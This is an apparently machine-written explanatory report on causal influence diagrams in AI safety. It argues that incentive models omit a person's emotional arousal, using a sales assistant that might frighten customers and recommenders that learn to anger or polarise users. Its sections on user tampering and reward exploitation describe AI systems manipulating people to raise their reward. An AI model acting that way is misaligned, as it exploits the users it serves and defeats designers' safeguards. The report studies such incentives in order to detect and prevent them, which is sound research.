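# Emotional arousal as a manipulation channel missing from AI incentive models

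## How incentive diagrams work and what arousal means

A causal influence diagram is a graph of causes and effects that marks which variable an agent decides and which variable it learns to maximise. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to find a system's incentives, meaning what it stands to gain by influencing, and can do so before anyone builds it. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists several uses, including studying systems that modify their own reward function and trying to define precisely what makes an AI system honest, deceptive or manipulative. The diagrams usually represent a person by her beliefs, opinions or preferences, with no separate variable for her emotions. Yet a system whose reward depends on what people do may gain by making them feel afraid, hurried, flattered, guilty or angry.

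A shop might train an assistant to sell a home-security subscription on its website, with a fixed reward for every sale. The assistant can plainly state the price and what the subscription covers, or it can alarm the customer by mentioning a burglary two streets away and warning about tonight. Both messages may be true, and the designers expressed no preference between them. How could an analyst predict which wording the assistant will learn?

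Testing an AI system on customers would show how it behaves, but would put them at risk. The alternative is to reason from its incentives. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that this lets us predict, imperfectly, what an agent will do without knowing how it works inside, provided it is smart enough to do what helps it reach its goals.

### The parts of a diagram

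The *decision node* is the agent's choice, here the wording. The *utility node* is the quantity the agent maximises, here the reward from sales. Every other variable is a *structure node* (some papers say chance node): how likely the customer thinks a burglary is, how alarmed she feels, how much money she has, and whether she buys. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second, so changing the first from outside could change the second, but not the other way round. Arrows into the decision node show what the agent can observe before it chooses. A *directed path* is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, and it may not loop back to its start.

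For the sales assistant, an analyst might draw these paths:

- wording → customer's estimate of the risk → purchase → reward
- wording → customer's alarm → purchase → reward
- customer's budget → purchase → reward

The last of them starts at the budget and does not pass through the wording. The assistant would sell more if its customers were richer, but its messages cannot make them richer. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar case, a system that recommends a calorie intake to improve a user's fitness. The right intake depends on how active the user is. The system cannot observe that directly, so it relies on the step count from a fitness tracker. It might do better if it could set the user's activity level, but in the diagram its recommendation has no effect on activity.

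### The instrumental control incentive

The 2019 paper still counted the user's activity as something the system could have an incentive to control, because it asked only whether the agent could get more utility if it could set the variable at will. Carey and colleagues objected that this test overstates the incentives that shape behaviour. Under it, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if no move could bring that about. They proposed a narrower concept, which *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls by its current name, the *instrumental control incentive*. An agent has this incentive on a variable if it can influence the variable and its expected utility would change as a result of that influence.

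Defining "through that variable" exactly requires a *nested counterfactual*, a what-if inside another what-if. Carey and colleagues illustrate it with a lecturer who can put a lecture online. Going online changes attendance, and it may also affect test results in other ways. To isolate the effect through attendance, we first ask how many students would come if the lecture were online, written $A_l$, where $l$ stands for going online. We then ask how the class would score if that many students came but the lecture stayed offline, written $T_{A_l}$.

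The sales case works the same way. Suppose the assistant sends the plain message. We ask whether this customer would buy if she were as alarmed as the other message would have made her, but learned only what the plain message tells her. If $X$ is her alarm, $d$ is the alternative wording and $U$ is the reward, then $X_d$ is the alarm that the alternative would have produced, and $U_{X_d}$ is the reward when her alarm changes to that level and the rest of the plain message's influence stays the same.

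The definition can now go into symbols. A policy is a rule for choosing a decision given what the agent observes, and an optimal policy is one that no other rule beats on expected utility. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is some context that can actually occur and some alternative decision $d$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \text{context}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \text{context}].$$

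The "context" is whatever the agent has observed, and one context is enough. If alarming customers helps the agent only when they mention a recent break-in, the incentive is still present. The requirement that the condition hold for "every optimal policy" makes the definition stricter. If the agent has even one optimal policy whose success doesn't depend on $X$ in any context, the incentive is absent.

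The definition uses ≠ rather than >, so an analyst who finds an instrumental control incentive still has to work out whether the system will raise or lower the variable. Suppose frightened customers close the page. The best policy is then the plain wording, and giving customers the alarm that the other message would cause would reduce sales. The two sides differ, so the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on alarm, but here it is an incentive to keep people calm.

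Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain instrumental control incentives without symbols in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. They imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that acts on the world only through a chosen variable and another that acts in every other way. The variable has an instrumental control incentive if the first copy affects utility.

### Reading the incentive off the graph

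At the design stage, an analyst rarely has the numbers needed to check the inequality. A weaker test uses only the graph. A diagram with a single decision *admits* an instrumental control incentive on $X$ exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node.

The proof has two parts. If no path leads from the decision to $X$, the decision cannot change $X$, and if no path leads from $X$ to utility, changing $X$ cannot change utility. In both cases the two sides of the inequality are equal, so there is no incentive. The second part covers graphs that do have a path from the decision through $X$ to utility. In any such graph, we can make each variable along the path copy the one before it and hold everything else constant. Utility then depends on the decision only through $X$, so the incentive exists in this model.

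In the sales diagram, alarm and the customer's estimate of the risk both pass the test, and her budget fails it. If the analyst adds a node for how well the customer sleeps that night, with an arrow from alarm and no outgoing arrows, that node fails too. The assistant may well ruin her sleep, but it gains nothing by doing so, and the criterion does not detect harm that is only a side effect.

Saying that a graph admits an incentive is a weaker claim than saying that an assistant has it. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues distinguish a graph, which shows only which variables can depend on which others, from a model, which adds the values each variable can take and the probabilities that link it to its causes. A graph admits the incentive when at least one set of numbers consistent with it produces the incentive. Whether a particular assistant has the incentive depends on the actual numbers. If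 alarmed and calm customers buy equally often, the assistant gains nothing by alarming them, whatever arrows the graph contains. The test is therefore strongest when it finds no path, because a missing path rules out the incentive for every set of numbers.

That holds only if the graph is right. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) warn in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that the correct nodes and arrows for a given training setup are often ambiguous or counterintuitive. For example, an analyst who omits alarm can still represent its effect on sales by drawing an arrow directly from wording to purchase. The diagram would correctly show that wording affects the reward, but not that it does so by causing alarm.

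The quantity in the definition is familiar to statisticians. Wording affects sales partly through alarm and partly in other ways. The part that passes through alarm is an *indirect effect*, and alarm is its *mediator*. The effect of swapping in the alternative wording, but letting the swap act on alarm alone, is called a natural indirect effect in the mediation literature. Carey and colleagues note that their definition amounts to a nonzero average effect of this kind under all optimal policies. This connection lets researchers use data on people to study a question about an AI system's incentives. The long-standing difficulty is that no customer ever reads the plain message in the exact state that the alarming one would have put her in, so any estimate rests on assumptions that an experiment on wording alone cannot check.

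The criterion applies to a single decision, but a sales conversation usually has more than one message. Everitt and colleagues describe two workarounds. The analyst can treat all decisions but one as fixed, which is unrealistic if the others would adapt, or treat the whole policy as one decision, which no longer shows which message the incentive applies to. An incentive also doesn't guarantee the behaviour. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system may fail to pursue an incentive because it had too little data or training, lacks the capacity, or settled on a policy that is only locally optimal. The analyst can therefore identify which wording is rewarded and expect a capable, well-trained assistant to find it, but can't be certain that a particular assistant will.

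### Affective state, arousal and valence

Giving emotion its own node requires deciding what values the node can take. An *affective state* is a person's emotional condition at a given time, including its kind, pleasantness and intensity. The term is deliberately broad. *There is no happiness in positive affect* uses "affect" to cover plain pleasure and displeasure, moods such as irritability, and emotions such as anger or embarrassment.

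Psychologists often plot emotional states on two axes, in what they call the circumplex model. *Valence* is how pleasant or unpleasant the state is. *Arousal* is the degree of bodily and felt activation, from calm to agitated. Excitement and distress are both high in arousal, though excitement is pleasant and distress is unpleasant. Relaxation and sluggishness are their pleasant and unpleasant counterparts at low arousal. Arousal is therefore different from feeling bad. A customer thrilled by a flattering offer can be as aroused as one who fears a burglar. Researchers sometimes infer arousal from activation of the nervous system but more often rely on what people report, according to *Relationship Between Valence and Arousal for Subjective Experience in a Real-life Setting*.

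In this model, fear is high arousal with negative valence. *Understanding shame, guilt, embarrassment and pride* describes the feeling of dread as the result of how a person interprets that bodily activity, given what triggered it. Anger has similar arousal and valence, so it is hard to tell an angry customer from a frightened one by those two values alone. Some researchers add a third dimension, dominance, which is roughly how much a person feels in control. For a diagram, it is simpler to record the kind of emotion alongside its arousal and valence.

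The source of an emotion matters too. *Integral emotion* comes from the decision at hand, like fear of burglary in someone choosing a security subscription. *Incidental emotion* carries over from something else, like anger the customer still feels about a quarrel at work. The assistant could profit from either, by stirring up her fear or by making the offer while she is angry. An emotion can be integral without being justified, as when a message inflates her fear of burglary out of all proportion.

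### Accounts of manipulation

An incentive to alarm people does not by itself make a system manipulative, and philosophers disagree about what would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three rough families. On the first view, manipulation *bypasses reason*. Taken strictly, this covers subliminal messages and hypnosis but almost nothing that people do to each other in ordinary life. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum defend a looser version that equates manipulation with hidden influence, but most people also call guilt trips and nagging manipulative, and those are hard to miss. The second view treats manipulation as *trickery*. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, which goes on to reject this account, describes trickery as an attempt to get someone to violate what the manipulator takes to be norms of belief, desire or emotion. Exaggerated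 fear fits this description well, except that a sales assistant may have no view on how frightened a customer ought to be. The third view treats manipulation as *pressure* to do something, which includes guilt trips and artificial deadlines that the customer sees clearly.

Carroll and colleagues leave the definition open and describe four axes along which definitions vary:

- *Incentives*: whether the system's training reward goes up if it changes a person's behaviour, beliefs, preferences or psychological state.
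- *Intent*: whether one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. They stress that this makes no claim about machine minds or moral status.
- *Covertness*: how far the person is unaware of the way the system is trying to change her.
- *Harm*: whether the influence leaves her worse off, which is the hardest to settle because people disagree about which changes are bad.

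Definitions in use include some of these elements and omit others. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that exposes manipulative tactics to users, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a person's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from that person. This definition explicitly includes emotions and does not require harm.

A causal influence diagram provides direct evidence about the first axis, but the others need separate evidence. Covertness is hard to judge even for the sales assistant. The customer knows that she is frightened and that the shop wants to sell her something, but she probably does not know that training favoured this wording because frightened people buy. Carroll and colleagues list several things a person might not know, including how the system decides, how its developers trained it and whether a system is operating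 at all, but say it is unclear which of these should count.

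## What existing incentive diagrams say about the person

Published diagrams of AI systems that influence people usually represent the person with one or two nodes. The labels vary by paper (opinions, interests, preferences, or "state"). Some papers mention emotion in the text but don't include a node for it.

### The content-recommendation diagram

An example that runs through this literature appears in *Agent Incentives*. An AI system chooses a series of posts to show a user, and its reward is the number of clicks. The designers want posts that suit her interests. They do not want the system to feed her polarising content so that she clicks more predictably. The diagram contains these paths:

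- original opinions → model of the user's opinions → posts
- original opinions → influenced opinions → clicks
- posts → influenced opinions → clicks
- posts → clicks

Only the influenced opinions and the clicks lie on a path from the posts to the reward, so only these two admit an instrumental control incentive.

In a smaller version of the example, the system displays either political or apolitical posts, $D$. Each arrow marks an input to a function. The user's opinion is $O = f_O(D, \varepsilon_O)$ and her clicks are $U = f_U(D, O, \varepsilon_U)$. The exogenous variables, $\varepsilon_O$ and $\varepsilon_U$, cover everything that affects opinions or clicks but has no node of its own. If emotion has no node, it must be part of the functions, the exogenous variables or $O$.

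Everitt and colleagues then explain why a system might act on its incentive. A more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the system may get more clicks by showing posts that stir strong emotions. In this explanation, posts affect clicks through the user's emotions, but the node between posts and clicks is labelled "influenced user opinions". Carey and colleagues had made nearly the same remark about that node a year earlier, and *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) keeps both the remark and the label. A survey, *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), retells the example with "provocative content" as the danger and the user's opinion as the thing to protect.

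The label matters to anyone checking for the problem. A post about a politician the user already dislikes can make her angry enough to click on the next three posts without changing her opinion of him. An auditor who compared her opinions before and after would not detect this effect.

As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions no longer increases the reward. To keep the effect of earlier posts out of that model, they suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone. That should work for opinions that drift over a long series of posts. But a headline can make the user angry enough to click within a single post, so the clicks on posts shown alone already include the effect of anger. The system would still favour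 the enraging headline, even though the redesigned diagram shows no incentive to influence the user's opinions.

### User states and hidden interests

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies recommenders that learn by trial and error over many rounds. Kasirzadeh and Evans begin with a diagram they call naive, which has a state, a recommendation and a reward for each round. The state records only behaviour, such as clicks in each category over the last hour, six hours and day.

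A user's click history doesn't fully predict what they will click on next. Two imaginary students, Alice and Bob, have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. Their histories are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a hidden variable for what the click history leaves out. A recommendation can change this variable, which affects later clicks and so later rewards. They call it user tampering when a system can increase its reward in this way.

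They describe the hidden variable as the user's interests, and a footnote explains that they use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. In their simulation, it consists only of the probabilities that the user will click on a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing article. Simulated users who see articles from the opposing side become more likely to click on articles from their own. Over 30 rounds, the system learned to find out which side a user was on, show her opposing articles even though she rarely clicked on them, and then get more clicks by showing her articles from her own side. It did this with every type of simulated user except the centrist.

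A real user might react that way because her convictions had hardened or because the opposing articles had made her angry. The same click probabilities would represent both cases, so the simulation can't distinguish them. Its result is more general because it doesn't depend on a particular psychology, but for the same reason "interests" is only one possible reading of what the system learned to change.

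Carroll and colleagues adapt this work into a diagram with a single node for the "user's state" in each round. That node is broad enough to include emotion, and they list moods and beliefs among the parts of a person that a designer might not want a system to have an incentive to change. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) also uses one general node for what it calls the delicate state, meaning whatever is hard to write a reward for and easy to exploit deliberately.

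There is a case for keeping the diagrams this general. Carroll and colleagues warn that the right nodes are often ambiguous, and that it is hard to draw clean boundaries between a person's preferences, her beliefs and the AI system itself. The system may not represent these separately. A separate node for alarm is therefore the analyst's choice about how to divide up a person, and it doesn't imply that the system has any concept of alarm.

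### Diagrams of deception

Research on deception is about false beliefs, so it has less reason to include emotion. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) represents deception as a game on a causal graph in which each agent has its own decision and utility nodes. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* credits Koller and Milch with first combining causal graphs and game theory in this way.

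In one of the games, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends or retreats, and a target who sees this decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points if the target doesn't attack and 1 point for the action that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. The target gets 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone. A weak signaller that retreats reveals its weakness, so the target attacks and the signaller gets 1 point. It gets 2 if it defends instead, so both types defend, and the target does best to leave defenders alone because nine in ten are strong.

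The graph has no node for the target's belief. Sahbane and colleagues infer belief from behaviour, using definitions from earlier work. The target believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the statement is false. The signaller deceives the target if it intentionally causes the target's decision and the target has a false belief that the signaller does not share.

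In the sales assistant example, fear can count as belief under these definitions. Suppose a customer correctly thinks a burglary is unlikely but buys the subscription because the message frightened her. If proof of the low risk would calm her enough to decline, she counts as believing that the risk is high, a false belief that she would sincerely deny. If she would buy even after seeing the proof, she has no belief about the risk under this definition, so the assistant cannot have deceived her about it.

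The game also assumes that the target chooses whatever serves it best, given what the signaller does. Someone frightened into a purchase she will regret does not fit that assumption. The recommendation diagram is more flexible because it treats clicks as an effect of posts and opinions, and does not require that effect to be rational.

### Diagrams from 2025 and 2026

A brief search for influence diagrams from 2025 and 2026 that include emotion found none, though a longer search might.

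Most of the recent diagrams found for this report address other problems. *MONA* (2025) presents a training method meant to stop agents from exploiting their reward over several steps, and its diagrams consist of states, actions and rewards. It proves that an ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive on the current state and all later ones, while an agent trained with the new method has one only on the current state and its rewards. If the state included a user's mood, the theorem would apply to it. The method would then remove the incentive to influence the user's mood over many steps, but not the incentive to provoke a reaction that earns reward immediately.

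In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language model draws its own diagram before it acts. It lists the external factors, its available actions and its objectives, and it revises the diagram as it learns more about the task. The diagram includes a node for emotion only if the model proposes one.

The closest thing to an emotional path is in a shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). It uses mediation analysis, which estimates indirect effects from data, to test which features of an AI system's messages account for people choosing sponsored products. It contains no influence diagram. One candidate mediator was the text's emotional tone, scored from 0 to 100 by a language-analysis program. In a model that included other features of the text, the estimated effect of tone on choice was zero to three decimal places (p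 = 0.554).

That is weak evidence about the customer's feelings because the program scored only the words. A flat statement that someone broke into a house two streets away last night may frighten her more than a paragraph of exclamation marks. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) does measure changes in people, across public policy, finance and health, but the changes it describes are in beliefs and behaviour rather than feelings.

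### Three ways to leave emotion out

An analyst can merge emotion into a broader node, drop it but keep a direct arrow from message to choice, or assume that messages affect choices only through beliefs. None of the works above compares these options, but each option's drawbacks follow from the definitions.

If the sales diagram merges the customer's beliefs and emotions into a single node, the path through that node remains and the graph still admits an incentive on it. The analyst knows that something about the customer is worth influencing, but not whether it is what the customer believes or how the customer feels. If the designers respond by protecting the whole node, they also stop the assistant from gaining by telling customers what the subscription covers.

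Merging can also hide an incentive when the analyst assigns numbers to the effects. Suppose the alarming message mentions the only burglary in the district this year, and most customers had assumed there were several. The message lowers their estimate of the risk, which loses 3 sales per hundred customers, but it also frightens them, which gains 3. If these effects add up and the message affects sales in no other way, the effect through the merged node is zero. In this model, the assistant has no incentive to influence the customer's state, although it has one to influence her alarm.

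Dropping alarm while keeping the direct arrow does no harm to predictions about sales. Leaving beliefs aside, let the wording be $D$, alarm $A = f_A(D, \varepsilon_A)$ and purchase $P = f_P(D, A, \varepsilon_P)$. Substituting the formula for alarm into the formula for purchase gives

$$P = f_P(D, f_A(D, \varepsilon_A), \varepsilon_P).$$

The diagram no longer includes alarm as a variable between the wording and the purchases, but every wording still leads to exactly the same purchases as before.

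We cannot recover the missing step from data on wording and sales, even if the shop also records alarm. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* shows why with two diagrams of the same situation. In both, the decision $D$ is 0 or 1 and a second variable $X$ copies it. Utility is $U = X + D$ in one diagram and $U = 2D$ in the other, which has no arrow from $X$ to $U$. Both diagrams give the same values of $X$ and $U for each decision, so no record of the agent's decisions and their results can distinguish them.

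The two diagrams give different results only if something changes $X$ without changing $D$. With $D = 1$ and $X$ set to 0, utility is 1 in one diagram and 2 in the other. Only the diagram with the arrow has an instrumental control incentive on $X$. If $X$ is alarm, then to tell the diagrams apart the shop would have to calm some customers who had read the alarming message and see whether they still bought.

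The belief-only assumption is the most dangerous of the three because it removes a path that exists. The diagram now contains only wording → estimate of the risk → purchase. Suppose both messages leave customers with the same accurate estimate, but 10 in 100 buy after the plain message and 13 in 100 after the alarming one. The diagram predicts equal sales. An analyst who checks that customers are well informed, but has no sales figures yet, would conclude that the assistant gains nothing from the alarming wording. She would be especially confident in this wrong conclusion because the path test is most conclusive when it finds no path. The pattern is realistic, since arousal changed purchases but not credibility in an experiment on fraud.

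Carey and colleagues also warn about proxies: removing the incentive on one variable achieves little if another variable leads the system to the same decisions. If designers protect a user's opinions but not her anger, and the posts that anger her are mostly the ones that polarise her, the system may keep showing her the same posts.

The analyst's placement of the utility node can also hide an incentive. Carey's example is Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the whole learner counts as the agent, its utility is the reward, and the path from action through next state to reward allows an incentive on the next state. If only the part that picks the action counts as the agent, its utility is the estimate, which depends only on the current state and the action. The next state is then a side effect and the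 incentive disappears from the diagram, although the physical system is the same.

One example of this structure is a sales assistant that picks the wording with the highest predicted chance of a sale. The customer's alarm comes after the prediction, so it is not on any path to the predicted value. But the prediction may be high only because alarmed customers bought in the past.

### Moods that precede the message

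Leaving out incidental emotion causes a different problem. Suppose the customer arrives still angry about her quarrel at work. Her anger affects both how she phrases her question to the assistant and whether she buys. If the diagram has no node for her mood, the mood becomes part of the exogenous variables for both her question and her purchase. This makes those variables dependent, but the definition in *Agent Incentives* requires them to be independent.

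The diagram is then wrong about what the assistant can use. If nothing connects the tone of her question to her purchase, the tone carries no useful information and an optimal assistant can ignore it. Once the analyst adds her mood, with arrows to both the tone and the purchase, the tone becomes a clue to how she will react, and the assistant may do better by pressing the offer on customers who write angrily. It still has no instrumental control incentive on the mood she arrived in, because nothing it writes can change that. But it may exploit her anger, which the test for control incentives does not cover.

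Omitting emotional arousal from the diagram also distorts estimates of the other paths. An anxious customer may rate the risk of burglary higher and also be more willing to buy anything that promises safety. An analyst who compares customers' risk estimates with their purchases without accounting for anxiety will credit beliefs with sales that anxiety produced. The rule still holds that a missing path means no control incentive, since its proof does not rely on independence. But the analyst can't reliably estimate how much of the assistant's success comes through customers' beliefs.

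## How strong emotion changes a choice

A frightened customer may buy the security subscription because fear has raised her estimate of the risk. She may also buy it to make the fear stop, whatever she thinks the risk is. In a diagram, the first explanation needs an arrow from fear to her estimate, and the second needs an arrow from fear directly to the purchase. Psychologists have a theory for each explanation, one about how particular emotions affect judgment and the other about how intense feeling affects what a person wants.

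### Visceral factors and tastes

People often do things that they believe, at the time, are against their own interest. Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, attributes this to *visceral factors*: hunger, thirst, sexual desire, cravings, physical pain, moods and emotions. A visceral factor feels good or bad in itself (usually bad), and it changes how desirable other things are. Anger, for example, is typically unpleasant and makes aggression more appealing.

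An economist could treat all of this as a change in tastes. Loewenstein gives four reasons not to:

- Whether someone would be better off with different tastes is an abstract philosophical question. Whether she would be better off calm than angry, other things being equal, is obvious.
- Visceral factors rise and fall predictably with circumstances and leave her dispositions as they were. Tastes change through slow experience and reflection, and the change lasts.
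- Visceral factors usually change faster.
- The brain produces them by chemical regulation, whereas tastes consist of information stored in memory.

The speed and reversibility of strong emotion matter most for an incentive diagram. A recommender may need many posts to change a user's tastes, but an assistant can frighten a customer with one message. The next day, her preferences may look the same as they did before the message.

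### Narrowed attention

Loewenstein argues that as a visceral factor grows stronger, it narrows attention in three ways. People focus on goods that relate to the factor and lose interest in others, so an addict will give up almost anything for a little of the drug. They also focus on the present, but only for those goods. A hungry person becomes impatient for food, but probably chooses between money now and money later as anyone else would. Finally, people focus on themselves, which is why interrogators can use hunger and lack of sleep to make prisoners betray their friends.

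If this is right, a frightened customer would pay a lot for protection, want it tonight, and think less about the partner who shares her bank account. But she would be no more impatient than usual to book a holiday.

A feeling's strength also changes the kind of effect it has. Someone slightly sleepy sensibly goes to bed early. At moderate intensity, people act impulsively and struggle to control themselves. For instance, they put the alarm clock across the room because they know they will want to sleep in. At the extreme they make no decision at all, like a driver who falls asleep at the wheel. Similarly, mild fear leads to reasonable precautions, and extreme fear leads to panic or immobility. Alarming customers more therefore won't necessarily increase sales, since a panicked customer may be unable to complete the order form.

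Phobias are the clearest case of emotion changing a choice without changing a belief. People with phobias typically know that the thing they fear is harmless, but the fear still stops them from acting on that knowledge. Earthquake insurance is a less clear case because its sales figures fit two explanations. People buy more of it after an earthquake, when the objective risk is probably at its lowest. The usual explanation is that a vivid event makes people overestimate the probability of another. Loewenstein suggests that it may instead, or also, make them more anxious when they think about one.

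### The propositions in symbols

Loewenstein writes a person's total utility over time as

$$U = \sum_t u(x_{t1}, \dots, x_{tn},\; a_{t1}, \dots, a_{tm},\; t),$$

where the $x$ terms are what she consumes at time $t$ and the $a$ terms are the intensities of her visceral factors at that time. In the simplest case at most one factor affects each good. We can then write $v(x, a, t)$ for the value she places on an amount $x$ of the good when the factor has intensity $a$ and the good arrives after a delay $t$. This is the *actual* value, the one her behaviour implies. The *desired* value, $v^d$, is the one she considers to be in her interest.

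His first proposition is that the gap between actual and desired value grows with the intensity of the immediate factor. Let $a'$ be a stronger fear than $a$, with both strong enough to matter. Then

$$\text{if } v^d(x', a', 0) = v^d(x, a, 0), \text{ then } v(x', a', 0) > v(x, a, 0).$$

Suppose a customer thinks one month of cover should be worth as much to her when she is badly frightened as three months when she is slightly uneasy. But when she is frightened, she will pay more for one month than she would pay for three months when uneasy.

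The second proposition is that this gap nearly disappears for decisions about the future, however short the delay. A calm person planning for tomorrow's fear gives it about the weight she thinks it deserves.

The third proposition is about impatience. Suppose a slightly uneasy customer does not mind whether she gets a basic alarm tonight or a better one next week, so $v(x, a, 0) = v(x', a, t)$. If her fear is stronger at both times, she will prefer the basic alarm tonight, so $v(x, a', 0) > v(x', a', t)$. Loewenstein considers this proposition especially easy to test because it does not involve desired value, which is hard to observe.

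The main rival explanation of impulsive choices is that people give extra weight to anything available immediately. Loewenstein objects that this does not explain why shops pump the smell of baking into a mall. He says it also does not explain Walter Mischel's results when he asked children to wait for a better treat. The children found waiting harder when they could see either treat, including the one they were waiting for, but a photograph of the better treat made waiting easier. Those results make sense if seeing the real treat made the children hungrier and seeing the photograph did not.

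A fourth proposition is that current feelings mildly affect choices for a time when those feelings will have passed, as when people shop for groceries while hungry and buy too much. The rest concern how people misjudge visceral factors they are not feeling. Loewenstein called them "propositions" to stress that all seven were tentative. He supports them with everyday cases and existing research, some of it his own, and reports no new experiment.

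### The hot-cold empathy gap

A *hot state* is a condition of high arousal in which immediate feeling dominates choice. People in a calm or "cold" state underrate its force, and psychologists call this failure the *hot-cold empathy gap*. Loewenstein's fifth proposition applies it to a person's own future. If $\hat{v}$ is the value she predicts she will place on something, then

$$\text{if } \hat{v}(x', a', 0) = \hat{v}(x, a, 0), \text{ then } v(x', a', 0) > v(x, a, 0).$$

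His sixth proposition applies the same idea to the past. Two purchases may have had equal value for a buyer at the time, but she will remember the one she made when her emotions were stronger as worth less, and wonder why she made it. His seventh proposition extends the earlier ones to other people. We underrate their feelings much as we underrate our own at another time.

In a study of childbirth that Loewenstein cites, most pregnant women said they wanted to avoid anaesthesia. Most changed their minds once labour became painful, and none did so before labour began. Women who had given birth before also reversed their decision, so they had not learned from the earlier pain to predict its effect. Poor memory for pain may explain this. When another researcher asked people to recall a painful event, 41% could recall none of the sensation. The other 59% could recall something of it, but nobody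 felt the pain again.

*Visceral Drives in Retrospect* (2006) describes experiments on how people explain past behaviour. Tired participants attributed behaviour mainly to visceral influences such as fatigue. Rested participants underestimated those influences and gave other reasons, whether they were explaining their own behaviour or someone else's. Telling participants to correct for their current state did not help.

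A more concrete exercise may work better. Loewenstein describes a study by Gold in which gay men recalled, as vividly as possible, an occasion when they had had unprotected sex. They picked out the justifications they had had in mind at the time and judged how reasonable these seemed now. Afterwards, 17% of them had unprotected sex at least twice, compared with 41% of men who saw educational posters and 42% of a control group.

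The gap makes people bad at judging how emotion influences choices. A calm customer who reads about the alarming message will probably doubt that it would sway her. If she has already bought the subscription, she may attribute the purchase to the product's features rather than her alarm. The analyst who draws the diagram is usually calm too, and may underestimate the strength of the path through alarm.

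### Why fear and anger can have opposite effects

In Loewenstein's theory, emotion acts mainly on what people want. *Beyond valence* (Lerner and Keltner, 2000) focuses more on how emotion changes what they expect. Most earlier researchers had compared good moods with bad ones and found that bad moods made people pessimistic. On that view, fear and anger should have the same effect, because both are unpleasant. Lerner and Keltner point out that both are also high in arousal.

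Lerner and Keltner start from the *appraisals* that produce an emotion, meaning the person's interpretation of what has happened. They propose that an emotion, once triggered, predisposes her to interpret later events in the same way, even unrelated ones. They call this predisposition an *appraisal tendency*. The six dimensions they use come from earlier research in which people recalled emotional experiences and rated them:

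| Appraisal | Anger | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty about events | High | Low |
| Pleasantness | Low | Low |
| Attention to the event | Medium | Medium |
| Expected effort | Medium | High |
| Control by people, not circumstances | High | Low |
| Responsibility of others, not oneself | High | Medium |

Certainty and control bear most directly on how much risk a person sees. Fear comes with a sense that events are unpredictable and outside anyone's control, so a fearful person should see more risk in new situations. An angry person is sure of what happened and sees it as under human control, so they should see less risk.

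In Lerner and Keltner's first test, 97 students answered questions about how prone they were to fear and anger, then estimated how many Americans die each year from 12 causes, such as strokes and floods, knowing that car accidents kill 50,000. The two traits tended to occur together (a correlation of 0.48), so Lerner and Keltner estimated the effect of each while holding the other constant. More fearful students gave higher estimates and angrier students gave lower ones. Both results were statistically significant, though the one for anger only narrowly. Because the study measured temperament and did not change anyone's emotions, it could not show that emotion caused the difference.

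Lerner and Keltner followed up with four studies in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001). Fearful people again made pessimistic estimates and cautious choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and took more risks. The pattern also appeared when the researchers induced fear or anger. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people, which a theory based on pleasantness alone cannot explain.

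After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues repeated the test on a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans and reported the results in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003). According to one researcher's account in Schneier (2008), *Security Perception*, they provoked the emotions with news clips about the attacks, which they chose through pilot tests. Unlike people in the laboratory studies, these participants already knew a lot about the events and felt strongly about them. Fear raised their estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the opposite.

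Lerner and Keltner also describe an experiment in which anger at a crime made people more punitive in unrelated cases, but only if the criminal had escaped punishment. In another experiment, anger had less effect when people expected to have to justify their judgments. A customer who must explain the purchase to her partner may therefore be harder to sway.

#### A large replication

Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the first three of the 2001 studies with 780 Americans recruited online. The original results were open to doubt because some p-values were slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05 and one study had compared only people with extreme scores. Lu and colleagues used everyone's full scores and registered their analysis in advance.

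Their results supported the theory for optimism about risk in general, for positive events and for ambiguous events, but not for negative events or for *risk preference*, meaning whether people choose a gamble over a sure outcome. Lu and colleagues also added hope, which is pleasant but, like fear, low in certainty and control. The theory implies that hope should resemble fear in judgments of ambiguous events, but they found no support for its predictions about hope. In *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, Chambers (2024) recommended the work after peer review.

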